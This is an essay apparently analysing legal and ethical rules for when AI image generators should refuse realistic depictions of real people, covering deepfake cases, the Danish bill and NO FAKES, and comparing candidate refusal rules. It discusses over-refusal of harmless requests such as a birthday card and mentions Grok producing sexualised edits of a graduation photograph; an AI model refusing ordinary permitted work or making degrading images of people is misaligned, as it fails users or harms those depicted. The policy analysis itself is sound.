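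On this account, Tranchin had agreed to promote underwear, to let EBY edit her video and to let it publish under her name. But nothing in the terms she describes let EBY change what she had chosen to show, as this edit did, even if EBY might argue that showing a sheer bra as sheer was reasonable. Cutting the video or brightening the picture would have changed only how it was presented.

A label reading "AI-edited" would have weakened her defamation claim, but not her contract claim or her claim under California's law on sexual deepfakes. It also would not have addressed her complaint that the company "disempowered and humiliated" her.

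Exceeding someone's consent doesn't always injure their dignity. Another model is suing Victoria's Secret for showing her whole face in a perfume advertisement when her contract allowed it to use less than 30 per cent of it, according to Law360's *Victoria's Secret Violated Deal For Instagram Ad, Model Says*. If she is right, the company broke its promise and owes her money, but few people would call the picture degrading. Francheska Pujols's complaint is closer to Tranchin's. She says Rainbow USA, a discount chain she modelled for, used AI to turn neutral photographs of her into sexualised advertisements after her contract had ended, according to Hoodline's *NYC Model Says Discount Fashion Chain Faked Her With Sexy AI Ads* (2026).

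The EBY case shows a weakness in image generators that rely on users' assurances of consent. An employee could have truthfully told the generator that Tranchin worked with the company and had agreed to appear in its underwear advertisements. A generator that checked only for consent would then have made the edit. The attestation that OpenAI introduced for Sora in 2026 had the same weakness, because people can agree to appear in a video without knowing what it will show. A generator should check whether the person agreed to this kind of picture, and it should refuse a sexual edit if it can't find out.

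### Permission and deception

Rothman classifies deepfakes by whether the people depicted authorised them and whether they deceive the public into thinking they are authentic recordings. The table lists her four classes.

| Class | Did the person agree? | Example | How Rothman would treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | No | A fake Tom Hanks advertising a dental plan | Often a wrong, but the law should allow some, such as non-deceptive political comment |
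| Authorised | Yes | A younger Tom Hanks in the film *Here* (2024) | Allow, unless it deceives the public |
| Deceptively authorised | Only on paper, or only to something else | Lovo's voice clones | Treat like an unauthorised deepfake |
| Fictional | No real person is depicted | The AI-generated actor Tilly Norwood | Allow if viewers know that the person is invented |

The third class is the most useful because it covers people who signed something without knowingly approving the resulting picture. It includes actors whose contracts predate digital copies and children whose parents sold the rights to their faces. Tranchin's case belongs there if EBY relies on its right to edit. Rothman fears that new laws will make such cases more common, and has criticised the NO FAKES bill in Congress for letting people license their digital copies on broad terms.

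Rothman's two tests work well for the living when the answers are clear. If a person knowingly agreed to a depiction and nobody mistakes it for a recording, there is seldom a reason to refuse it. But the tests don't distinguish between unauthorised depictions that deceive nobody. A labelled video of King reading from his "Letter from Birmingham Jail" and a labelled video of him robbing a grocery store get the same answers. Rothman recognises that such depictions can still degrade people, and that some deserve protection because they tell stories about historical events or comment on politics. Choosing between the two King videos therefore requires judging how each one treats him.

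### Whose dignity is injured?

A dead person can't consent to being depicted. An estate can give permission, but what it holds is closer to property than to the dead person's own consent. In the United States, generally nobody can sue for defamation of the dead, and appropriation is the only one of the four privacy torts that can outlast the person depicted. In 1982, in a dispute over plastic busts of King, the Supreme Court of Georgia held that his right of publicity had passed to his heirs. California lets heirs control a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death. These rights determine who may license a dead person's likeness, but they don't establish whom a degrading picture harms.

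One answer is that the video harms the dead person. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted a version of this in its 1971 *Mephisto* decision, about a novel based on a dead actor. It held that the state's duty to protect human dignity does not end at death. Rothman takes the more common American view that the dead can no longer suffer personal injuries. Keren-Paz's point about a person assaulted while unconscious doesn't quite refute her, because the unconscious victim still exists. It is hard to explain how a video made in 2025 could make anything worse for King, who died in 1968.

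Rothman focuses instead on the living, drawing on *Postmortem Privacy* (2024), which she wrote with the law professor Anita Allen. They use the term "future-decedents" for living people who may be troubled by how others will depict them after they die. Their interest in what happens after their death is real, and the law already recognizes it by enforcing wills. It is strongest for those who leave instructions, and Allen and Rothman would have the law follow a dead person's wishes in some cases. An actor who doesn't want to appear in insurance advertisements after death can put that in writing. King left no instructions about AI videos, so the argument applies to him only indirectly, because people who see how he is depicted learn what may happen to them.

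The other group is relatives and others close to the dead, whom Allen and Rothman call the "relational-living". Their distress is easier to see. After videos of the actor Robin Williams spread, his daughter Zelda asked people to stop sending them to her and wrote that "it's NOT what he'd want". Arizona and Louisiana have passed laws on the use of dead soldiers' identities, partly to protect the dignity of surviving relatives.

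But grief is a different injury from being degraded, and American courts have been reluctant to restrict speech to prevent grief. Albert Snyder lost his verdict against the people who picketed his son's funeral, despite the distress they caused him. The argument from relatives also requires living relatives. It would protect King, two of whose four children are alive, better than a man who died without family, even if both appeared in the same humiliating video. The argument also weakens with each generation. Nobody would now refuse to make a picture of Abraham Lincoln to spare his relatives.

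Relatives who speak for the dead may cause other problems. After a man killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage incident in Arizona, Pelkey's sister made an AI video in which he seemed to address the court at the killer's sentencing. She plainly meant to honour him, and everyone in the room knew he was dead. The video visibly moved the judge, but an appeals court later found that it had carried "undue emotional weight", according to gen-ai.news' *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (2026). The sister could say what she thought her brother would have wanted, but presenting her guess in his voice made it sound like his testimony.

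New York gives heirs rights over digital copies of some dead people, but it used to impose liability only for copies that were "likely to deceive the public". A law signed on December 11, 2025, removed that condition, Rothman notes, so heirs can now object to copies that deceive nobody. The new law fits the King family's complaint better than the old one did, but it still doesn't make dignity the test, because a right that heirs can license covers flattering copies as well as degrading ones.

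### Depicting history

King's family had good reason to object to the grocery store videos, but OpenAI's pause covered every depiction of him. A teacher could no longer use Sora to show a class King preaching in Montgomery, and a student could not use it to stage an argument between King and Malcolm X about non-violence. Actors could still perform these scenes, but most teachers and students can't afford to hire them, and King's face and voice can make a distant event feel closer.

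The same realism can damage the historical record. A convincing clip of King endorsing a policy he never mentioned may lose its watermark and end up in a documentary. This is a problem of deception that arises whether or not the family approves of the clip, and a durable label would mostly solve it.

Giving families control creates a different problem, because they have reputations and income to protect. A film-maker who wanted to dramatise the FBI's bugging of King's hotel rooms would have to show King's flaws, and an estate could refuse for that reason alone. Graves also worries about the precedent for the living. If a company removes depictions when an influential family complains, a president who dislikes how Sora portrays him can apply much more pressure.

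Judging the videos by what they show would be better. The grocery store clips used a racial stereotype to humiliate King and had nothing to do with his life or ideas, so OpenAI could have refused them without waiting to hear from his estate. The scene in Montgomery degrades nobody and should not need the estate's permission. Relatives' objections should still count as evidence about the depiction, but not as a veto. They should count especially in the first years after a death, because relatives may know why a scene is cruel when a stranger would not.

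King's estate has approved uses that many of his admirers found demeaning. In 2018 it let Ram Trucks use one of his sermons in a Super Bowl advertisement, although King had used the same sermon to criticise people who buy cars they can't afford. Someone might respond to that advertisement with a video of King as a truck salesman, clearly labelled as satire. The policy OpenAI announced in 2025 would let the estate block that video.

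## Denmark's imitation right and the NO FAKES bill: control without proof of harm

OpenAI offered King's estate a right of control, since the estate could veto a video without showing that it harmed anyone. Legislators in Denmark and the United States have drafted laws that would give everyone a similar right. A refusal rule based on this right is the main alternative to one based on dignity. It depends only on whether a depiction is realistic and whether the person agreed to it, so nobody has to judge whether the depiction is degrading.

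### The Danish bill

Denmark's government and six other parties agreed in June 2025 to add protection against deepfakes to the country's Copyright Act. The culture ministry notified the European Commission of a draft that October (Kulturministeriet, *Act amending the Copyright Act*, 2025). The English text, *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, would add a section 73a prohibiting anyone from making realistic digital imitations of a person's face, voice or other physical characteristics available to the general public without their consent. The right would protect foreigners as well as Danes and last for 50 years after the year of death. By that count, King's protection would have ended in 2018. A separate section would protect performers against imitations of their performances.

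Danish law already dealt with many of the worst cases. The criminal code punishes sharing material that improperly manipulates someone's appearance, and producing it if it is sexual. Marketing law prohibits using someone's picture in an advertisement without consent. The new right would go further because the person depicted would not have to show that anything improper happened. Its drafters mainly wanted to give people a clear legal basis for demanding that platforms remove imitations, as EU law already requires them to do with illegal content. A court could also order removal, but the law firm Lindahl explains in *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* that infringers would not face the Copyright Act's criminal penalties.

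The draft exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power or society. The exemption does not apply if the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests, such as their health, reputation or property. In *Spørgsmål 29*, the Danish parliament's culture committee (Kulturudvalget) relays a concern from the legal think tank Justitia that Danish law has no clear definition of "misinformation", so satirists may not know when they lose their protection.

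That limit on satire concerns deception. A labelled video of a minister eating from a dog's bowl would stay exempt if it was mainly satire, however much it humiliated her. But a pleasant, labelled video of her neighbour gardening would need the neighbour's consent.

The draft was meant to take effect on July 1, 2026, but the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, did not introduce the bill in parliament until October 8. It still needed parliament's approval, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the bill keeps the satire exception and the limit on it. Stampe hoped it would become law at the new year.

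Stampe had a personal reason to support the bill. Someone had turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. In B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), she concedes that such a video may say "satire" at the end or appear on a satirical page. She still found it a violation to see her face and body, in a picture she had taken herself, turned into something that wasn't her. She expects courts to struggle to tell real satire from satire claimed as an excuse.

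### The American bill

NO FAKES is the most prominent U.S. proposal for a federal right over one's likeness. Senators introduced it in 2024 and a revised version in April 2025. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The 2025 version of the NO FAKES bill defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual's voice or likeness. The definition covers works in which the individual did not perform or appear, and recordings of real performances if a material change affects the performance's fundamental character. It therefore excludes a cartoon of a senator or real footage with brighter colours.

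| | Danish draft (2025) | NO FAKES bill (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited without consent | Making a realistic imitation available to the general public | Making a replica available to the public, or supplying a tool designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of particular people |
| Satire and parody | Exempt, unless seriously dangerous misinformation | Exempt, unless sexually explicit |
| News and history | Some existing copyright exceptions for reporting current events apply | News, documentary and biographical uses exempt, within limits |
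| Is a label a defence? | No, though it may help show that satire is not misinformation | No |
| After death | 50 years | 10 years, renewable up to 70 if heirs keep using the likeness |

The Danish right and the NO FAKES bill mainly regulate publication, and neither requires a general-purpose image generator to refuse private requests. A company that had its model refuse every realistic likeness made without consent would be going beyond both, so it would need another reason for the refusals.

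### Why control might matter in itself

The philosopher James Ravi Kirkpatrick offers one such reason in *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026), which begins with a thought experiment by Carl Öhman. A man uses photographs that a woman has posted online to make a pornographic deepfake of her. The technology guarantees that nobody else can ever see it or learn that it exists. The deepfake therefore doesn't harm her career, reputation or peace of mind, but Kirkpatrick thinks the man has still wronged her, much as a trespasser wrongs a homeowner by walking through an empty house and disturbing nothing.

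Kirkpatrick explains both wrongs by saying that people have an interest in deciding what others may do with certain things, whatever the consequences. Homeowners have this authority over their houses, and he argues that people also have it over their faces and voices, because they use these to act and speak in front of others. Someone who makes a deepfake produces a performance in another person's name and takes over a decision that belonged to that person.

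His second example removes the falsehood as well. A pornographic actor has made a scene that anyone can watch. Someone films a body double repeating it frame by frame, then puts the actor's face on the double. The video reveals nothing new and shows only what the actor really did. Kirkpatrick believes the maker still wrongs the actor, and compares the maker to a creditor who forges a debtor's signature on a cheque for exactly the amount owed. He thinks a disclaimer wouldn't help, because admitting to a forgery doesn't make it permissible.

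The comparison with a forged cheque works less well for deepfakes that are labelled from the start. A creditor who writes "I signed this myself" across the cheque hasn't really forged anything, and no bank will pay him. Kirkpatrick could answer that the wrong doesn't depend on confusing anyone, but then the comparison no longer helps to explain the wrong.

The first example also depends on the deepfake being pornographic. Suppose the man had secretly made a video of the woman flying a kite instead. He would still have used her face without permission, but I doubt many people would think he had seriously wronged her. Kirkpatrick himself describes the sexual video as an act of subordination that treats her as a prop for someone else's gratification. A dignity rule can address that objection without a general right of control. Respondents in Brigham and colleagues' survey were likewise far more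 tolerant of fake sports videos than of fake sex videos.

Kirkpatrick says his account is for people who share his intuition, and he accepts that those who see a private deepfake as an extension of fantasy may not. Keren-Paz, who would exempt purely private fakes from liability, evidently doesn't share it.

A general right over one's image might also prohibit too much, so Kirkpatrick distinguishes depicting someone from simulating them. Painters and caricaturists depict a person by interpreting the face through their own skill, and they need no permission. A deepfake generator simulates a person because it processes their biometric data (the measurable features of their face or voice) to produce a new performance. Showing a hairdresser a stranger's photograph is also harmless, because it doesn't make the stranger appear to do anything new.

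This protects ordinary art, but it makes the wrong depend on how someone produced the picture. A painter skilled enough to match a photograph is allowed to show a senator on all fours, but a user who can't paint isn't allowed to ask a generator for the same scene. Under the theory, even an AI-generated cartoon of the senator may be wrong, since the generator has to draw on what it learned from photographs of his face. Both bills avoid that result by covering only realistic imitations.

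### Restoring dignity to the right of publicity

The law professor Michael Goodyear defends a broader right on historical grounds. *Dignity and Deepfakes* compares deepfakes and the internet with the portable camera and the mass press of the 1880s and 1890s. In each period, a new way of copying faces arrived together with a way of spreading the copies. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis wrote their 1890 article, which Chief Judge Parker dismissed in *Roberson*, in response to the camera and the press. Goodyear argues that the right that grew out of the article originally protected feelings as well as income, and that courts came to overlook feelings during the twentieth century, especially after the human cannonball case. He would remove the commercial-use requirement, which excludes most degrading deepfakes in the states that have it.

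Goodyear also has a practical reason for using the right of publicity. Section 230 makes an exception for intellectual property, so if the right of publicity counts as intellectual property, a platform could be liable for a deepfake after ignoring a complaint about it. The Ninth Circuit held in 2007 that the exception covers only federal intellectual property, but the Third Circuit held in 2021 that it includes state publicity rights. NO FAKES would avoid this dispute by declaring that the right it creates is intellectual property.

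Goodyear's account of dignity is too broad to serve as a refusal rule on its own. He lists three dignitary harms from deepfakes: loss of control, damage to reputation, and ostracism and shame. If loss of control is enough, every unauthorised likeness injures dignity, and we can no longer use the word to distinguish the dog's bowl from the kite. Goodyear partly deals with this by having courts consider the degree of harm, the speaker's intent and the value of the speech when they apply the First Amendment. But courts would then weigh harm only after the speaker has had to defend a lawsuit. That is better than ignoring harm, though a user whose request a model refuses has no later stage at which anyone weighs it.

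### Who else gains control

Because the right of publicity doesn't specify a harm, judges have no clear injury to weigh against free speech, and Post and Rothman find the judges' decisions erratic. A California court let a video game company use the likeness of Manuel Noriega, the former dictator of Panama, while a federal appeals court rejected a free speech defence for a game that used college athletes' likenesses. Courts have also disagreed about posters, comic books and films. Post and Rothman found about 18 published decisions on the right from the 1970s and 112 from the 2010s, so the inconsistency affects more and more speakers.

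A pure right of control has the same defect in a stronger form. Public discourse is largely about people who would prefer to be left out of it or shown differently. If those people can forbid any realistic depiction, they can edit what others say about them. Exceptions for satire and news reduce the problem, but speakers must still prove that their work qualifies. Under a dignity rule, a speaker may depict someone unless there is a good reason to object.

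Exceptions also bring back the judgements that a right of control was supposed to avoid. It is a fairly factual question whether a video is realistic or whether its subject agreed to it, but judges have to interpret the video to decide whether it is "mainly" satire. The judges in the Mühl case couldn't agree on the meaning of the work before them.

Rothman objects on different grounds, which should trouble people who value control most: if people can license a right, someone else may end up controlling it. NO FAKES would let an adult license a digital replica for up to ten years, in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. Suppose a singer of 19 licenses her voice to a record company for "new recordings and promotion". At 28 she may hear it in a song she despises, and the company will have her signed permission. She would have more control if the law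 required her approval for each recording, as Sora's cameo settings partly did by letting people delete individual videos.

Bernt Hugenholtz, a copyright scholar, has made a related criticism of the Danish bill, calling it and a similar Dutch bill on deepfakes the right idea in the wrong legal framework. In October 2025, the Danish parliament's culture committee asked the minister to respond (Kulturudvalget, 2025). The committee noted that copyright traditionally helps people share and exploit creative work through licences and payment, whereas the bill is meant to stop sharing. The framework matters less if courts read consent narrowly, but a law modelled on copyright encourages companies to treat a person's face as something to acquire.

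### LeBron James and the betting app

A lawsuit by the basketball player LeBron James shows how one likeness can give rise to both commercial and dignitary grievances. On November 17, 2026, he sued the makers of Bron, an app that uses AI to research sports bets. CBS News' *LeBron James sues makers of AI sports-betting app* (2026) reports that he accuses them of violating his publicity rights and trademarks. According to Inquisitr's *LeBron James sues Bron over 'willful, bad-faith tactic' using his AI likeness* (2026), their advertisement showed an AI-generated figure scrolling through the app in a locker room. The figure had James's voice and tattoos and wore his number 23 jersey with "Bron" on it. The advertisement got about a million views before it was removed, and James says the company faked his endorsement to sell subscriptions. He wants damages, the money the defendants earned and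 an order against using his name.

Most of this complaint is commercial. The company allegedly took something James sells and confused customers about whether he had sold it. Sitting in a locker room with a telephone isn't degrading, and if the company had paid his price for the same advertisement, he would have no complaint. A notice saying "AI-generated, not endorsed by LeBron James" would remove most of the confusion, but the company would still be using his fame for free.

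Qoly's *AIの偽レブロンが賭けアプリを宣伝……レブロンがスポーツ賭け情報アプリ運営会社を提訴へ* (2026) reports that a line spoken by the figure suggested a kind of betting that the league forbids its players to do, and that this hardened James's position. A fee would not obviously cure that, because the line presents him as someone who would cheat his own sport. The line injures his reputation if viewers believe it. He may feel insulted even if they don't, as Tom Waits did when an imitation of his voice was used to sell crisps, but a court would have to decide whether one line is highly offensive.

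A right of control lets James win without separating these grievances, but it doesn't help a model decide how to respond to a fan who asks for a picture of James eating cake in the same locker room. The fan isn't selling anything or insulting anyone, yet a model applying a control rule would refuse the picture for the same reason it would refuse the advertisement.

### What a model would refuse

Suppose an office worker uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a realistic picture of her on a mountaintop with a birthday cake, to print on a card. The picture flatters her and will fool nobody. Under a pure control rule, the model must refuse because she hasn't agreed, and asking her would spoil the surprise. The Danish draft probably wouldn't prohibit the card, since sharing it within an office doesn't make it available to the general public. But OpenAI's current service terms, read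 literally, already require her express consent.

A newspaper might want a realistic illustration of a former minister giving evidence in a courtroom that bans cameras. Under a control rule, the model would have to refuse unless the minister agreed, even if the paper labelled the picture clearly and its reporter had watched the testimony. Caution is reasonable here because readers expect a newspaper's pictures to be photographs, but the editor could address this by asking for a drawing or a notice inside the frame.

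An AI following the same rule would refuse a groom who wanted his late grandmother in a wedding picture, since she never agreed to it, unless the company let her heirs agree for her. It would also refuse to depict the naked president in *South Park*. None of these refusals would count as over-refusal, since the policy requires them.

One advantage of the rule is that people would disagree much less about whether a picture is realistic and shows a real person than about whether it is degrading. A model that applied the rule would also protect people who object for reasons a stranger couldn't guess, such as a woman who has left a violent partner and doesn't want new pictures of herself in circulation. But the model usually can't tell whether the person depicted has consented, which is the rule's third element. If it accepts whatever users say about consent, the rule protects almost nobody,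 and if it doesn't, it has to refuse nearly every realistic picture of anyone except a user who can prove who they are.

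## What decides the cases: four candidate refusal rules compared

Adobe's stock-image marketplace already comes close to refusing every realistic picture of someone who hasn't agreed to it. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated in June 2026, bars contributors from referring to known real people in generative AI prompts. The principle behind such rules is popular. In a survey of Americans, 84 per cent agreed that the law or other safeguards should protect individuals from unauthorised use of their voice and likeness, according to Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025). But people can hold that view and still want to see a president mocked, so the figure doesn't show how many would accept everything a strict consent rule refuses.

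Image generators don't follow a common rule for depicting real people. In 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked six of them to show fifteen public figures at the scene of a protest. Columbia Journalism Review reports that almost anything was possible with Grok, while Sora was highly restricted. ChatGPT's generator depicted about half of the figures, including Kamala Harris and JD Vance. A picture of Harris at a protest doesn't degrade her, but people may believe it's real, and she hasn't agreed to it. Whether a model should make the picture depends on which of those facts counts as a reason to refuse or allow it.

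### The seven cases side by side

The table compares the seven cases on eight facts. Three of the cases are sets of rules, so the table uses a typical depiction for each: a labelled sex video of an actress for the laws on sexual deepfakes, the chemistry teacher at the dog's bowl for OpenAI's opt-out, and the colleague on the mountaintop for the Danish and American bills.

| Depiction | Identifiable? | Realistic? | Deceptive? | Labelled? | Sexual or degrading? | Consented to? | Public figure? | Public concern? |
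|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hustler*'s parody of Falwell | Yes | No | No | Yes | Both | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harris parody video | Yes | Yes | To some viewers | In the title only | Insulting, but neither | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sex video of an actress | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Both | No | Yes | No |
| Grok's edit of a graduation photograph | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Only by Grok's name on the post | Both | No | No | No |
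| Teacher at a dog's bowl | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Degrading | No | No | No |
| King robbing a grocery store | Yes | Yes | No | By a watermark | Degrading | No, he is dead | Yes | His life is, but the robbery isn't |
| Colleague on a mountaintop | Yes | Yes | No | No | Neither | No | No | No |

Everyone in the table is identifiable and nobody agreed to the depiction, so those two facts can't explain why the actress's video seems wrong and the birthday card doesn't. Deception explains little more, because only the Harris video is likely to have misled many people. Fame alone doesn't decide the cases either, since Falwell and the actress are both public figures. Their cases differ because *Hustler* was commenting on how a preacher behaved in public, while the sex video contains no commentary.

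The most informative comparison is between Falwell and the teacher. Both depictions humiliate a man without fooling anyone. *Hustler* did so in words, as part of an argument about a well-known minister, while the pupil's picture looks like a photograph and makes no point about anything the teacher has done. A good rule therefore has to depend on realism, degradation and public conduct together.

### Four rules and their worst results

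Each rule below tells a model when to refuse.

- **The deception rule.** Refuse a realistic depiction of an identifiable person if an ordinary viewer would take it for a recording of a real event, even with the label that the generator attaches.
- **The consent rule.** Refuse a realistic depiction of an identifiable person who has not agreed to a depiction of that kind.
- **The offensiveness rule.** Refuse any depiction of an identifiable person, realistic or not, that a reasonable person in the subject's position would find seriously degrading.
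- **The combined rule.** Refuse a realistic depiction without consent if it is sexual, or if it is degrading in another way and doesn't comment on a public figure's public conduct. Also refuse any realistic depiction, with or without consent, that viewers would take for a recording despite its label.

Legislators have proposed versions of the simpler rules. Denmark's bill depends on consent, while a French bill introduced a year earlier focused on compulsory labels for AI-generated images on social networks, according to *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026). The offensiveness rule resembles the standard that Sugarman and Boucher would apply to all the dignitary torts.

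| Depiction | Deception rule | Consent rule | Offensiveness rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hustler*'s parody of Falwell | Allow | Allow, since it isn't realistic | Refuse | Allow |
| Harris parody video | Allow with a notice in the file | Refuse | Allow | Allow with a notice in the file |
| Sex video of an actress | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Grok's edit of a graduation photograph | Allow with a notice | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
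| Teacher at a dog's bowl | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| King robbing a grocery store | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Colleague on a mountaintop | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Allow |

The deception rule fails on the actress's video, and a decision about Meta's platforms shows why. In *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post, considered two AI-generated pictures. One showed a nude woman who resembled an Indian public figure, and came from an account that described itself as sharing only AI-generated images of Indian women. The other, posted to a Facebook group for AI creations, showed someone groping a nude woman who resembled an American public figure. Anyone who read the hashtags or knew the group could tell that the pictures were fake. The Board still wanted both removed, and rejected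 labelling as a remedy because the harm came from people sharing and viewing the pictures, not only from people being misled.

The consent rule is too strict about the birthday card, but it can also allow too much. If a candidate for mayor asks for a realistic video of himself pulling a child from a river, the rule allows it because he has agreed to the depiction, even though voters may believe the rescue happened. Rothman notes that a deceptive deepfake can harm the public whether or not the person depicted authorised it. Formal consent also doesn't always mean much. Popp quotes Rothman's warning that, under the NO FAKES bill, a licensed replica of someone could appear in pornography without that person really knowing they had authorised it.

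Under the offensiveness rule, a model would refuse to write the Falwell parody because it was extremely degrading. The model could still produce dangerous fakes that don't degrade anyone, such as a cloned voice of a city's election chief politely announcing the wrong date for the vote. The rule also leaves out context because it depends only on how bad the treatment is, and the same treatment can be degrading in one setting and fair comment in another. A Jotwell review of Post and Rothman's article notes that identifying the context in which someone used the likeness is especially important for the interests in control and dignity.

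The combined rule gives the most defensible answers in the table, as expected, since those cases shaped it. It gives bad results in some other cases. For example, a model following it would refuse to depict the naked president in *South Park*, because the scene is realistic and shows him nude. The usual substitute, a drawing, would lose the joke. An exception for nudity that makes a political point would allow the scene, but then anyone could get a realistic nude of a politician by adding a political point to the request.

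The combined rule may also allow a picture that leads to someone's death. In its 2024 decision, the Oversight Board mentions an 18-year-old woman in Kohistan, a remote region of Pakistan, whose father and uncle reportedly shot her dead after a digitally altered photograph of her with a man went viral. Many people elsewhere would see nothing sexual or degrading in a picture of a woman standing beside a man, so a model following the combined rule might make one and attach a notice, which somebody could remove.

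The consent rule would require the model to refuse. A company could get the same protection by assuming that any private person who hasn't said otherwise does not consent. That default seemed right for the chemistry teacher, but it would also require the model to refuse the birthday card. The combined rule permits the card because most pictures people make of their friends and relatives are harmless. A company with many users in places where such a picture can endanger a woman would have good reason to choose the stricter default there.

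### The combined rule as ordered questions

The combined rule is new, and no court has adopted it. It draws on several areas of law, taking its degradation test from the privacy torts, its treatment of consent from *Pavesich*, and its allowance for public conduct from *Hustler*, *Snyder* and *Gertz*. To apply it, a model would answer six questions in order.

1. **Is a real person identifiable?** If not, the rule doesn't apply.
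2. **Would the result look or sound like a recording?** If not, the rule doesn't apply, though other policies may.
3. **Did the person agree to this depiction?** If so, go straight to question 5, and make the depiction if it passes.
4. **Is it of a kind that degrades the person whether or not anyone believes it?** If it is sexual, refuse. Otherwise, go on.
5. **Would viewers believe it, and would a label cure that?** If they would believe it and a label would work, add one. If a label wouldn't work, refuse.
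6. **If it is degrading but not sexual, does it comment on a public figure's public conduct?** If so, make it. If not, refuse.

The last question applies only to degrading depictions. The scheme doesn't cover sexual images of minors, which a model must refuse outright, even if they are drawings.

#### Who is identifiable?

A name or an uploaded photograph usually identifies the person. A description, such as the teacher's red beard and green cardigan, may also do so if the request shows that the user has a particular person in mind. Chance resemblance is harder to judge. In *O'Shea v. MGN* (2001), an English judge dismissed a libel claim by a woman who looked like the model in a pornographic advertisement. Keren-Paz doubts that decision and would hold people liable for distributing an invented sexual image if others reasonably took it to show a real woman.

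That may be a sensible way to compensate her, but it can't guide a refusal. A generator that invents a face can't detect that somebody in another town has the same one. The model should refuse only when the prompt, the uploaded material or the finished picture points to a particular person.

#### What agreement settles

People who agree to a depiction give up their own complaint about it. Kirkpatrick thinks an unauthorised deepfake can wrong someone without harming them, and that a deepfake someone freely authorised doesn't wrong them even if it harms them. Some authorised deepfakes do a great deal of good, such as synthetic voices for people who can no longer speak because of a degenerative disease.

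But the subject can't consent on behalf of the audience, so even with the subject's consent, we still have to ask whether the audience would believe the depiction. This is why the depiction of the mayoral candidate's river rescue still needs a notice.

The model should assume that a person hasn't agreed to a sexual picture unless it has good evidence otherwise. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* supports that assumption. The case concerned a video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. A user reported it as an AI-generated impersonation of a friend, who had already closed her account. Meta left the video up, partly because the woman hadn't reported it herself and the company had no other indication that she was real. The Board overruled Meta and said that AI-generated impersonation of this kind is non-consensual by default.

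#### Why degradation comes before belief

The test for degradation applies the "highly offensive" standard on the assumption that every viewer knows the picture is fake. If a reasonable person in the subject's position would still find it seriously degrading, a label can't solve the problem, and there is no point in asking yet whether viewers would believe the picture.

In Kugler and Pace's surveys, labels helped only with non-sexual deepfakes. This supports putting the questions in this order for sexual pictures, and is also a reason to keep the category of non-sexual degradation small. Kugler and Pace asked about conduct such as drug use rather than humiliations like the dog's bowl, so there is less evidence that people think a label is useless for such humiliations.

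The Oversight Board describes a similar division in Meta's rules. The company treats sexualised composites of real people as inherently unwanted, so it can remove them without a complaint from the subject. It generally waits for the subject to report other unwanted manipulated pictures. A generator can't wait for a report, but it can follow the same logic by refusing sexual pictures outright and looking more closely at the rest.

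Even the word "sexual" can be disputed. Meta said the woman in the tight dress would count as "near nude" under its policy on intimate images shared without consent, but not under its policies on nudity or harassment. Culture also matters. In a comment to the Board on the 2024 cases, the human rights organisation Witness gave the example of a deepfake of a Bangladeshi politician in a bikini, which could do serious harm in Bangladesh but might not be actionable elsewhere. Under the combined rule, the bikini counts as sexual everywhere if the user added it to a picture of someone who was wearing more, for the same reasons that applied to Grok's edits.

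#### Why public conduct comes last

A model that first checked whether the subject was a public figure might allow the two pictures in the Oversight Board's 2024 decision, because both resembled famous women. If this check comes last, it protects only harsh but non-sexual ridicule of people for what they do in public life.

Public conduct doesn't excuse deception either. Rothman thinks protection for speech is weakest when a deepfake is likely to pass for an authentic recording, because it then damages the public debate that free speech is supposed to serve. This weaker protection does little harm to satirists, since satire depends on the audience eventually getting the joke.

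### Eight new requests

The seven cases helped to produce the combined rule, so they are a poor test of it. The next table applies the rule to eight other requests, each for a realistic picture or video unless otherwise stated. Only the candidate has agreed to be depicted.

| Request | What decides it | Result | Is the answer contestable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A politician in a clown suit | The ridicule isn't seriously degrading | Make it, with a notice if people might believe it | No |
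| A private ex-partner weeping and begging the user to come back | It degrades a private person | Refuse | Yes, if the request is only for her in tears |
| A celebrity in a fake arrest photograph | People would believe it, and an ordinary label is easy to remove | Refuse, unless the notice is part of the scene | Yes |
| A sexual caricature of a president | A drawing doesn't look like a recording | Draw it, but refuse a realistic version | Yes |
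| Two film stars fighting and discussing a scandal | A label prevents belief | Make it with a label | Yes |
| A politician embracing an official whom his voters dislike | It looks like a news photograph | Make it only with a lasting notice | No |
| A little-known factory owner lapping water from the river his plant polluted | It is degrading, but comments on his part in a local controversy | Make it with a label if the controversy is public | Yes |
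| A candidate rescuing a child, at the candidate's own request | He agreed, but voters would believe it | Make it only with a lasting notice | No |

#### The clown suit

Someone who depicts a politician in a clown suit is calling the politician a fool, which is one of the most common criticisms of politicians, so the risk here is over-refusal. In August 2024 a Facebook user posted the poster for the film *Dumb and Dumber* with the faces of Kamala Harris and her running mate, Tim Walz. As in the original, the two figures were pinching each other's nipples through their clothes. Meta removed the post under its ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings", then restored it after the Oversight Board took up the case. In its summary decision, the Board called the post a commonplace satirical image and worried that such mistakes suppress criticism of candidates during an election (Oversight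 Board, 2024).

The mistake is understandable, because the picture shows two people touching each other's breasts. A model that checked only for bodily contact would repeat it. But the joke comes from the film, and the pose presents the candidates as idiots rather than objects of desire, so the picture should pass the test for sexual content.

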